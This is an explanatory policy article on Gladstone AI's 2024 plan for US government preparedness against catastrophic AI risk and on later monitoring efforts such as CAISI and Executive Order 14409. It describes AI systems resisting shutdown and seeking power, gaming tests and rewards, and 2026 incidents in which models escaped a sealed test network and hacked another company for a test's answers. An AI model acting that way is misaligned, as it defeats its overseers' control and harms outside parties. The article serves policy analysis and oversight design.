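# Gladstone AI's 2024 plan for US government preparedness, early warning and AI safety research funding

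## The plan, its authors and the case for government capacity

The Gladstone plan is a set of recommendations to the US government on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Gladstone AI, a four-person consultancy, delivered it to the State Department on 26 February 2024 and released it to the public on 11 March. The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris wrote it with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall 2024) uses "catastrophic" for events up to and including human extinction, and some of its proposals are far-reaching, namely a licensing agency for AI developers, criminal liability, export controls and new international law. It also recommends more modest measures to build government capacity. The government would set up an office to monitor the field, train its officials, agree on warning signs, write contingency plans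 and fund safety research. These measures concern what the government itself knows and can do, whatever rules it later sets for AI companies.

The State Department paid for the plan but did not endorse it. According to a notice on its first page, the authors are responsible for the contents, and a department official told CNN that the document does not represent the government's views, as Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Despite the similar name, the plan is separate from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Executive Order 14179 called for, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*.

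### How the plan came about

The Harris brothers began briefing US officials on AI risk in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risk was significant but said another team or department was responsible for it, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Late that year, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks across agencies, took an interest. After briefings from Jeremie Harris and Beall, the bureau put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. The company's account, quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, dates the commission to October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tender dates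 from that October, but public records date the contract to November. The State Department did not answer Time's question about what the bureau decided.

Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, is Gladstone's chief technology officer, and Jeremie Harris is its chief executive. They previously ran an AI start-up. They told the technology news site VentureBeat that they left it after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, convinced them that AI systems would keep improving as developers trained larger ones with more computing power. Beall was the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and led its work on AI education, according to the Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*. By the time the plan came out, he had left Gladstone to start a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise unlimited money, to get AI safety legislation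 passed in 2024.

The authors say the work took thirteen months. They consulted more than two hundred people in the US, British and Canadian governments, at cloud computing providers and AI safety organisations, and at frontier labs. They define a frontier lab as an organisation that builds cutting-edge general-purpose AI and whose research aims at, or could plausibly lead to, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they give OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. They define AGI as a system that can outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains.

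### Weaponization and loss of control

The plan addresses two risks. The fullest account of both is in *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), which explained them to the State Department in November 2023.

Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. The authors' examples range from mass cyberattacks and tailored disinformation to drone swarms and the design of biological or chemical weapons. They say dangerous abilities tend to emerge alongside useful ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, learned to write code during its training, and a model that can write code can write malware even though nobody designed it to. Developers cannot rule out such abilities before release, because no current test can show that a model lacks a given ability, and users sometimes discover new ones years later. Altering a finished model also costs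 little. Building one from scratch requires very expensive computing power, but a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) can add dangerous skills. Experimenters have accidentally removed a model's safety training for less than a dollar. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall it.

Loss of control is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and that they can no longer contain it. The argument for taking this risk seriously starts with the problem that developers do not know how to write down exactly what they want. They train a system on a measurable stand-in instead, and the system learns to score well on that. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to earn points in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Its makers wanted it to race, but it learned to circle in an enclosed part of the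 course, hitting walls and collecting points. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

An AI system may fail to learn even a well-chosen goal, which is called a failure of inner alignment. In a game called CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location rather than to the coin, and nobody could have told the difference until the coin moved.

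The authors argue that such failures are dangerous because of what a very capable system would do with a wrong goal. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, controls more resources and keeps its goal unchanged. They therefore expect power-seeking, meaning that sufficiently capable systems would resist shutdown and accumulate resources, even without malice or a survival instinct.

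The boat and coin examples are good evidence that training can go wrong in these ways, but much weaker evidence for power-seeking. For that, Harris and colleagues rely on a mathematical definition of power as the range of options open to an agent, experiments with simple agents in simulated environments, and what they describe as early signs in the models of 2023. They think the danger arises above a capability threshold that they admit is unknown, and they concede that specialists disagree about how hard alignment will be. They also write that a power-seeking system, if left to operate, "will necessarily cause large-scale physical destruction", but the evidence they cite does not show that this is inevitable.

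Gladstone AI put weaponization and alignment failure ahead of other risks, such as ordinary accidents and a gradual handover of economic decisions to machines, partly because it already saw mild forms of both. Another reason was that licensing and reporting rules aimed at these two risks would give the government oversight capacity it could also use for the others. The third reason was diplomatic. Weaponization gives rival countries a motive to race each other, but they also share an interest in caution because a system that nobody can control endangers the country that builds it too.

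### Five lines of effort

The authors sort their recommendations into five lines of effort, a term from military planning for a group of measures with a common purpose.

1. **Interim safeguards.** Over one to three years, the executive branch creates an AI Observatory to monitor advanced AI, imposes temporary safety and security rules on developers, sets up a task force to oversee those rules, and controls the supply chain for advanced AI.
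2. **Preparedness.** Agencies form working groups, train staff, agree on indications and warnings (observable signs of a coming threat, chosen in advance) and write contingency plans.
3. **Research and standards.** The government funds technical safety research, including alignment research, and develops safety and security standards.
4. **Domestic law.** Four years out and beyond, Congress creates a licensing agency and a regime of civil and criminal liability.
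5. **International law.** The United States seeks binding international safeguards, an agency to verify them, and joint supply-chain controls with its allies.

Edouard Harris summarised the order of the plan's five lines for VentureBeat as stabilising the present situation, strengthening safety and security capabilities, and then putting in place the laws that would let developers scale up their systems safely. The first line is meant to gain time, the second and third use that time, and the last two make the arrangements permanent. The capacity measures are therefore the AI Observatory in line 1 and all of lines 2 and 3.

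The preparedness measures also inform the regulation that follows. The authors express their margin of safety as an "AI breakout timeline", meaning the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system that equals the current best. Their example aims for 18 months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. They present the figure as an illustration and expect regulators to set their own, depending on how much lead time the government's contingency planners need. If no such planners exist, or they don't know what they would do with 18 months, a regulator has little basis for choosing 18 months over 6 or 60.

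Harris and colleagues call their recommendations "semi-flexible" and accept that existing offices could in some cases take on work that the plan assigns to new ones. The government's later actions can therefore be judged by whether any office did the AI Observatory's job, even if none was created under that name.

### The argument for capacity

The authors give three main reasons why the government should build its own capacity. One is that AI develops so fast that events could overtake ordinary policymaking before its results take effect, so the government needs people already watching and plans already written.

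Another argument is that understanding of advanced AI is uneven across the government, while an effective response would need many agencies to recognise the same warning signs and act together. The brothers were passed from office to office, which fits this argument but may also reflect a slightly different problem. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT, policymakers consistently took the risk seriously once someone explained it clearly, but were unsure what to do about it. The main obstacle seems to have been that no office was responsible for the problem, rather than that officials failed to understand it. That supports a monitoring office and contingency plans at least as strongly as it supports training courses.

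The remaining reason is that the labs underinvest in safety. The first company to reach AGI may take most of the economic rewards, so each lab has a strong incentive to build more powerful systems quickly and little incentive to pay for precautions that bring in no money. But some safety research evidently pays for itself. According to the plan's own survey, alignment researchers invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and became a key part of ChatGPT's commercial success. The argument for public money is strongest for research that does not pay for itself, such as work on controlling systems that nobody has built yet.

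One can accept these reasons without believing that catastrophe is likely. This distinguishes the capacity measures from the plan's best-known proposal, a legal ceiling on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt that ceiling. Harris and colleagues acknowledge, as Egan reports, that regulation could be harmful if AI develops more slowly than expected. In that case, a monitoring office and unused contingency plans would cost some money but do little other damage. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" as well as real threats. Someone with that mixed view could reject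 the ceiling and still want the government to monitor AI development.

### What the interviews can show

The plan includes concerns from people inside AI labs, several of which Perrigo (2024) reproduced in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. One person said a lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though the lab considered AGI a near-term possibility. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab judged that it was gaming its safety tests. The authors withheld the names of the people and the labs.

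The authors spoke to more than two hundred people, so a handful of alarming remarks could have come from the most worried few, even if everyone else thought the precautions adequate. To draw a conclusion about the labs, a reader would need to know how many lab employees the authors asked and what share of them thought their employer unprepared. The employees they spoke to may also have been more worried than their colleagues. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that the authors had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, and contented employees had less reason to seek them out.

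The one set of risk estimates has similar problems. Gladstone AI asked experts at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. According to Egan, the plan describes these estimates as informal and likely subject to significant bias. "Global and irreversible effects" could also cover many events well short of a catastrophe.

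GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris, comes closest to a reply. Harris explained that the team sought out executives and policy, safety and capabilities staff at the top labs, along with academics, AI auditors, civil society groups and people sceptical of AI risk. It also held workshops at which government specialists in weapons of mass destruction criticised the analysis and the recommendations. This is a fair answer to anyone who suspects that the team consulted only people who already agreed with it. However, Harris gave GZERO no figures, so the interview does not supply the missing proportion.

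The interviews show that some people with inside knowledge had serious concerns, and that many of them kept quiet in public because they expected to lose their influence if they spoke out. They do not show how common those concerns were, which leaves a real gap in the case for the licensing agency. The gap matters less for the capacity measures and may even support them, because if outsiders cannot tell whether a few frightened employees are typical of a lab, the government has a reason to want an office that can find out.

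### Gladstone's business

Gladstone sells some of what its plan recommends. A vendor directory's entry, *Gladstone AI*, lists training programmes, AI products and consulting for national security customers. Craft's company profile, *Gladstone AI*, also lists AI Tracker, a platform for following advances in AI as they happen. If the government took the plan's advice to invest heavily in educating officials, the market for Gladstone's courses would grow. The company's briefings also preceded the tender it later won.

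Gladstone AI has a product called AI Observatory, the same name as the proposed monitoring office, but the two are otherwise unrelated. The product is a web application that uses GPT-4 to search and summarise procurement contracts for government buyers. Another of the company's products, AI Tracker, is closer to what the office would do.

Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the founders set up Gladstone because the government needed technical advice on AI risk that was "independent of big tech or groups with ideological biases", and they saw nobody else providing it. Independence from AI labs and advocacy groups doesn't rule out a conflict of interest from Gladstone's own sales. Most of the plan, including the licensing agency, would bring the company no obvious revenue, and Harris and his brother expected many people in the AI industry to find their proposals overzealous. The training recommendation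 is the exception because Gladstone sells courses, so the case for it needs support from people who don't.

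## An office to monitor frontier AI, and interim safeguards

The AI Observatory is the first measure in the plan, and several later ones would depend on its findings. Harris and colleagues want it to keep the government's view of advanced AI "up-to-date and reliable". The office would follow what frontier labs are developing, study how the government should prepare for an AI emergency, and coordinate information sharing.

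An office monitoring frontier AI would need regular contact with people at the labs and, ideally, some access to unreleased models. The dangers that worry Gladstone AI often arise inside a lab, before the public has heard of a model. Training may give a system an ability that nobody intended, or thieves may copy a model from a lab with weak security. An office that relied on company announcements and product launches would learn of these problems too late.

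The Observatory would use that knowledge to help planners prepare for emergencies. If it learned that a lab's newest model could carry out most of a cyberattack by itself, planners would want to know how soon other developers would catch up, whether anyone could still contain the model, and which agencies would have to act. Other officials would write the contingency plans, but they would need the Observatory's estimates of which scenarios had become plausible and how much time was left.

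The office's findings would naturally go to the many agencies that would have to respond together. A shared assessment would save each agency from producing its own, and officials would have somewhere to send a warning.

### Interim safeguards and the power to impose them

Because monitoring alone would not oblige a lab to change anything, the plan pairs the Observatory with the interim safeguards, which it calls RADA ("responsible AI development and adoption") safeguards. One model for them is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which commits the company to add specified precautions as its AI systems reach specified levels of ability. The plan would extend such commitments to other developers and along the supply chain. An interagency AI Safety Task Force would coordinate the rules and oversee how developers carried them out. Since the rules closely resemble those that the proposed licensing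 agency would later enforce, the task force would also help prepare for that agency.

The executive branch would carry out all of this, but a president can impose rules on private companies only under an existing law. The plan names four candidates, including the Defense Production Act, and concedes that they might not apply. Congress passed that act in 1950 to let the president direct industry to meet national defence needs. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but limiting what a company may build is a much larger demand. A company with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason to challenge such a limit in court.

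If no existing law can be used to require the safeguards, the fallback is to ask labs and cloud computing providers to adopt them voluntarily. This may not work because the labs are racing each other, and a lab that accepts a burdensome limit will fall behind those that don't. Voluntary rules may still help where the precautions are easy to adopt or a company already wants them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published voluntary safety policies by the end of 2023, and a request from the White House might persuade other developers to meet the same standard. Such a request is much less likely to persuade a lab to stop training a larger model, or a cloud provider to turn away a paying customer.

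The Trump administration tried a voluntary approach in September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. The president and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). The accord shows that companies will sign voluntary terms that leave them free to keep building, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a limit on what they build. Without a monitor, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies are keeping even these promises.

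### Would a better-informed government make better decisions?

Monitoring should be the least controversial part of the plan, because someone in government should know what is happening in AI, and an office that only watches and reports doesn't restrict anyone.

A coherent argument supports that preference. An office that looks for problems will find some, and once officials know of a problem, they come under pressure to act. The rules they produce may look little like what experts recommended, because interest groups reshape them. Such rules are hard to repeal, and large companies learn to use them against smaller rivals. Anyone who thinks government intervention in AI will usually do harm should therefore expect better information to lead to more harm.

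The weakness of this argument is that governments also intervene when they know little. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It did so after Anthropic's partners reported ways of getting around the model's controls. Three months earlier, the company's leaders had told the White House that the system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the discussions. In both cases the warning came from the company or its partners. A government with no independent view of the technology still acts in an alarming case, but it has to rely on others to judge how alarming the case is. The objection is stronger against giving a monitoring office powers of its own, since its staff would then have both a reason to find problems and the means to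 act on them.

### CAISI as a substitute for the Observatory

By late 2026, the nearest thing to the Observatory was a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced AI models for safety and capabilities. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

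The 2025 White House plan widened CAISI's role by putting it in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, according to *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, a response from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the plan's emphasis on CAISI's standards work and its attention to the risk that AI could help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But CNAS (2025), another think tank, observed that the plan is a "high-level blueprint" that leaves open questions about legal authority.

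CAISI has carried out some of this work. The Wilson Center lists published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, made jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute, of the cyberattack and defence capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. Such evaluations help the government judge how far its main rival has come, which the Observatory would also want to know. They don't cover unreleased systems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which were Gladstone's main concern. The public record also doesn't show how agencies use CAISI's findings in procurement, the protection of critical infrastructure or other decisions.

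The centre then stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why. It could still be useful as a monitor, because the Observatory would mainly inform officials, and CAISI may still be briefing them. But outsiders can no longer judge how good its work is, or whether it is doing much.

CAISI's budget is small for its job. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The British institute receives about eight times as much, ABC News reports, although the leading American labs are in CAISI's own country. Advocates of a larger centre have called for at least $84 million a year.

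Congress has moved some way towards that figure. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire, but withdrew that too. The cap may matter as much as the money, since a monitoring office needs staff who can understand what a lab shows them.

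CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a desire to have CAISI's leaders closer to where the White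 House makes AI decisions.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the tech industry, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A warning that goes directly to the president's staff is more likely to get a quick response than one that travels up through the Commerce Department. But officials who work for the White House may hesitate to report that a model is dangerous when the president wants companies to press ahead, and Harris and his co-authors wanted a picture that was reliable as well as current. Publishing the evaluations would be one safeguard against this, but CAISI has stopped publishing them.

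### Executive Order 14409

CAISI cannot evaluate an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a procedure for this, though an intelligence agency has the lead role:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. The results determine whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model".
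2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it early.
3. The government can help the developer choose those partners.

The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators can find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Every step is voluntary for the companies, and the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) emphasised in its summary that the order creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

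Critics have concentrated on the tests and on how voluntary the procedure will remain. IAPS pointed out that the order did not settle how the government would define which models it covers. Officials had until 1 August to set that definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. There are good reasons to classify a test that shows which cyberattacks work, but outside researchers then cannot check whether the government's choice of models is sensible.

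Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the decision to let an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI as significant. The firm also warns that the review window and the trusted-partner tier could become requirements in practice. For example, a developer that skipped the review might find it harder to sell to the government afterwards. Early access to a powerful model is also worth money, and because the government helps choose the trusted partners, officials could favour some companies over others.

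For the Observatory's purposes, the order has two larger gaps. It covers only a model's cyber capabilities, so a system that could help design a biological weapon, or that resisted its makers' control, would not qualify on those grounds. The 30 days also come late in a model's development. By then the lab has trained the system and may have been using it internally for some time. Loss of control, as Gladstone describes it, could begin during that internal use. Even so, the order offers the government a regular look at some of the most capable American models before their release, which Harris and his co-authors feared the government would lack.

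### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force that superficially resembles the plan's AI Safety Task Force. The "Super Intelligence Force" brings together senior officials from several agencies under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four officials named here comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

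Gladstone's task force would oversee mandatory safeguards, whereas the Super Intelligence Force has none to oversee. Trump asked it to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead in AI, and to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. He did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted.

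It could still solve the problem the Harris brothers encountered in 2021, when no office took responsibility for AI risk. An official with a warning about AI now has an obvious person to take it to, the head of the intelligence community. In November the White House also said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers. That is the closest the administration has come to the Observatory's study of emergencies, but AI is changing so fast that a single report will soon be out of date.

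### Evaluators inside the labs

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They can see things that a government tester with a finished model cannot, such as how a lab uses its own systems internally and whether its staff follow its published safety procedures. They are also well placed to find out whether the worried employees Gladstone interviewed were typical of their colleagues.

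However, embedded evaluators depend on the company's consent, and a lab with something to hide can decline to invite them. Unlike them, a government office can compare labs that would never show each other their work, combine what it learns with classified intelligence on, say, a foreign attempt to steal a model, and take a warning straight to officials with the power to act. An Observatory would probably want embedded evaluators as a source, but it could use them only if their agreements with the companies let them tell the government what they saw.

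## Training officials, warning signs and contingency plans

The four measures in the plan's second line of effort build on one another. Harris and colleagues propose first bringing together and training the officials who would have to respond to an AI emergency, so that they can then agree on warning signs and plan for them.

### Interagency working groups

The executive branch would set up working groups for the plan's five lines of effort. The most useful thing a group could do is settle which agency watches for a given danger, whom that agency tells and who decides on a response. Until then, nobody will know which officials most need training.

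Gladstone's list of people to involve is sensible, but it includes almost everyone and doesn't separate those who matter most from the rest, which would be a problem in an emergency. If an AI agent were breaking into hospital networks, a few agencies would have to act within hours, while the others could wait for a briefing.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study by Egan, Michaels and Withers that CNAS published in November 2025, makes a narrower proposal. It recommends a single group on AI and national security, led by the White House science office and the National Security Council, with CAISI closely involved. The government already had a council of chief AI officers, but that council coordinates agencies' own use of AI, which takes different expertise. The new group would also report to Congress, quarterly at first, so that lawmakers would learn before an emergency which powers the agencies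 lacked.

The Super Intelligence Force of October 2026 could do some of this work, but it leaves out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the operators of essential services protect their networks. Experts quoted by Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force* say the group could struggle to work with those operators without CISA.

### Education and training

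Gladstone wants education and training programmes across the government, so that more officials can recognise a danger and understand a colleague's warning. The suggested topics are reasonable, but busy officials couldn't absorb them all, and the plan doesn't rank them. An emergency manager needs to know what an out-of-control AI system might do and whom to call, much more than how developers train it.

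Gladstone sells training, so independent evidence that officials need it is useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* provides some. Members of the institute's working group suspected that policymakers knew little about loss of control, so the institute ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis, and concluded that the suspicion was correct. However, two exercises are a small sample, and the organisers expected the result.

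Exercises may also be better training than courses. They reveal which gaps in people's knowledge would matter in a crisis, so they could be used to set priorities, which Gladstone's list lacks. The research organisation RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers, work out what a crisis means and recommend a response.

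CISA held two AI exercises in 2024. The first brought together the FBI, the NSA, companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and observers from four allied countries, according to Egan and colleagues. CISA (2025) drew on both exercises for a playbook published the following January, which sets out voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI incidents.

### Indications and warnings

Intelligence agencies use indications and warnings to spot a threat early enough to respond. Applied to AI, the method has four steps:

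1. Officials choose indicators, meaning observable events that would suggest a threat is approaching. One might be a model copying itself to an outside server.
2. They set thresholds. A single copy made during a lab test might call for attention, and several made in ordinary use might call for action.
3. They assign watchers. Each indicator gets an office that is responsible for it and has access to the necessary data.
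4. They tie each threshold to a response, such as a call to the lab or the activation of a contingency plan.

Officials define warning signs and plan responses in advance because a warning sign is tempting to explain away once acting on it has become difficult. The AI Observatory would be well suited to monitor many of the indicators.

The Institute for Security and Technology has developed part of such a framework for loss of control. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal (as with the CoinRun agent) and a gradual loss of alignment after release. All seven had already appeared, both in experiments and in products, by the time the institute published its list. Their appearance alone therefore gives little warning, and officials would have to rely on the institute's severity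 scale. The scale runs from level 0, with no indicators observed, to level 5, at which control has fundamentally failed and the harm is widespread.

An incident in July 2026 exposed a weakness in that scale. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in a sealed environment with no internet access. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) recounts that the models found previously unknown software flaws and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a computer with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that it held the test's answers.

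Level 1 of the scale covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations, while level 4 includes measurable harm. The OpenAI models were in a controlled evaluation but harmed another company, so officials could have argued for either level. Classifying incidents by where the damage occurs, rather than where the model was running, would avoid that argument.

The institute also left concrete countermeasures to later publications, so reaching one of its levels doesn't yet trigger any response. Executive Order 14409 comes closer to a complete framework for cyber abilities. The NSA's tests supply the indicator and the threshold, and the response is early access to the model, which only gives officials more time to examine it.

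### When to sound the alarm

A threshold has to leave enough time for the response. The example below is an illustration and does not come from the Gladstone plan.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon": the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the horizon on its largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose officials fear a model with a horizon of 300 hours, about seven and a half weeks of full-time work, because they think it could run a major cyberattack alone. Suppose also that they need twelve months to prepare. In that time the horizon grows by a factor of

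2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

The warning threshold therefore has to be about 30 hours. METR found that public models already reach up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks, so these officials would have to start preparing almost immediately.

This calculation assumes the trend continues. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, the horizon would grow only about 3.3-fold in a year, and an alarm set at 30 hours would go off about eleven months too early. The example also assumes that success on software tasks reliably predicts the ability to carry out an attack, which may not be true.

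Another assumption is that officials can see the best models. According to CNAS, labs' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. If that gap persists, an office that sees only public models should set its warning threshold at about 20 hours, which public models have already passed.

Preparation time matters as much as the trend. If a ready-made plan cut preparation from twelve months to 3.6, the alarm could wait until the trend reached 150 hours. Officials would then have much better evidence of the danger before they had to act, and less reason to act on a false alarm.

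### Contingency plans and breakout timelines

A contingency plan sets out who decides in a particular scenario, what legal powers they have and what they do first. Somani, Friedman and colleagues argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) for comprehensive emergency protocols, because failures of advanced AI could spread across essential services. These protocols deal with damage that has already begun. Egan and colleagues also want "policy playbooks" for changing the rules quickly when a model shows a dangerous new ability.

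Ordinary rulemaking is too slow to keep up with AI, since a new federal regulation typically takes two to three years. Even the 2025 White House plan took officials 180 days to write, and by the time it came out, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete had nearly tripled.

Planners would also need to check the government's legal powers beforehand, because some of the obvious ones may not apply. Presidents have relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared since 1976. But the act requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it probably wouldn't cover an American lab that lost control of its own model. CISA can issue emergency directives with deadlines of hours or days, but these bind only federal civilian agencies and companies that run systems for those agencies, so CISA can't use them to give orders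 to an AI lab.

The restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 show what can go wrong when a response isn't planned in advance. The Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models worldwide within hours, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) signed by five Democrats. The department lifted the last restrictions eighteen days later. An exercise with the company could have revealed the difficulty of checking nationality before the order was issued.

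Contingency planners would also help regulators choose a breakout timeline, which is roughly the number of months an actor's chips would take to perform the calculations needed to train a system equal to the current best.

Suppose planners need 18 months to prepare for a hostile group with a system as capable as GPT-4. The regulator estimates, under worst-case assumptions, the computing power needed to train such a system in 18 months, and stops unlicensed actors from getting more. If the planners needed only 6 months, the regulator could allow three times as much.

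Such a limit becomes less effective over time. If better algorithms cut the calculations required to a third, the 18 months become 6 with the same chips. The breakout timeline also assumes that the actor starts from scratch, so it hardly applies to a group that steals a finished model or downloads a published one.

Some readers took the plan's figures as proposals. Gladstone replied that the figures only showed how a regulator could calculate consistent limits, and that any fixed number might soon be out of date.

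### Incident response under the 2025 White House plan

The 2025 White House plan includes some similar measures. It directed NIST, CAISI's parent body, to work with industry on including AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams. NIST did part of this in October 2026, when it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for AI developers. The guidance covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed and breach their operator's controls. It recommends that developers monitor for unexpected activity, keep evidence, shut the activity down, verify containment before restarting the agent and notify the government. The guidance is mainly for labs, however, and agencies need their own plan for responding when a lab reports an incident.

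The White House plan also told CISA to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, so that security officers would consult their agency's chief AI officer and CAISI. It is unclear whether CISA has done so, but Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA issued guidance in December 2026 on attacks that use AI.

Progress was slower on a centre through which infrastructure operators would share warnings of AI threats. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that six months after the White House plan called for the centre, a CISA official described the work as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities may take over some of the centre's role. Egan and colleagues had urged the government to include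 AI companies in the centre because those companies would probably be among the first to notice an incident.

Egan and colleagues saw these provisions as a good foundation with an important gap. The provisions would help information reach the right officials but include no way to change policy quickly if those officials learn that the current rules are dangerously inadequate.

The study also recommends a board to investigate AI incidents, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence. The closest precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, had neither and completed only three major investigations. The Trump administration had dismissed the Review Board's members by early 2025.

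### The incidents of summer 2026

According to CNAS, OpenAI apparently did not know that its models had escaped until about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack. No government office oversaw internal models of this kind, so officials depended on the companies for information. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

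Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. Anthropic's agents had broken into the systems of three companies. A Meta model hacked an outside service after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access during a test, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

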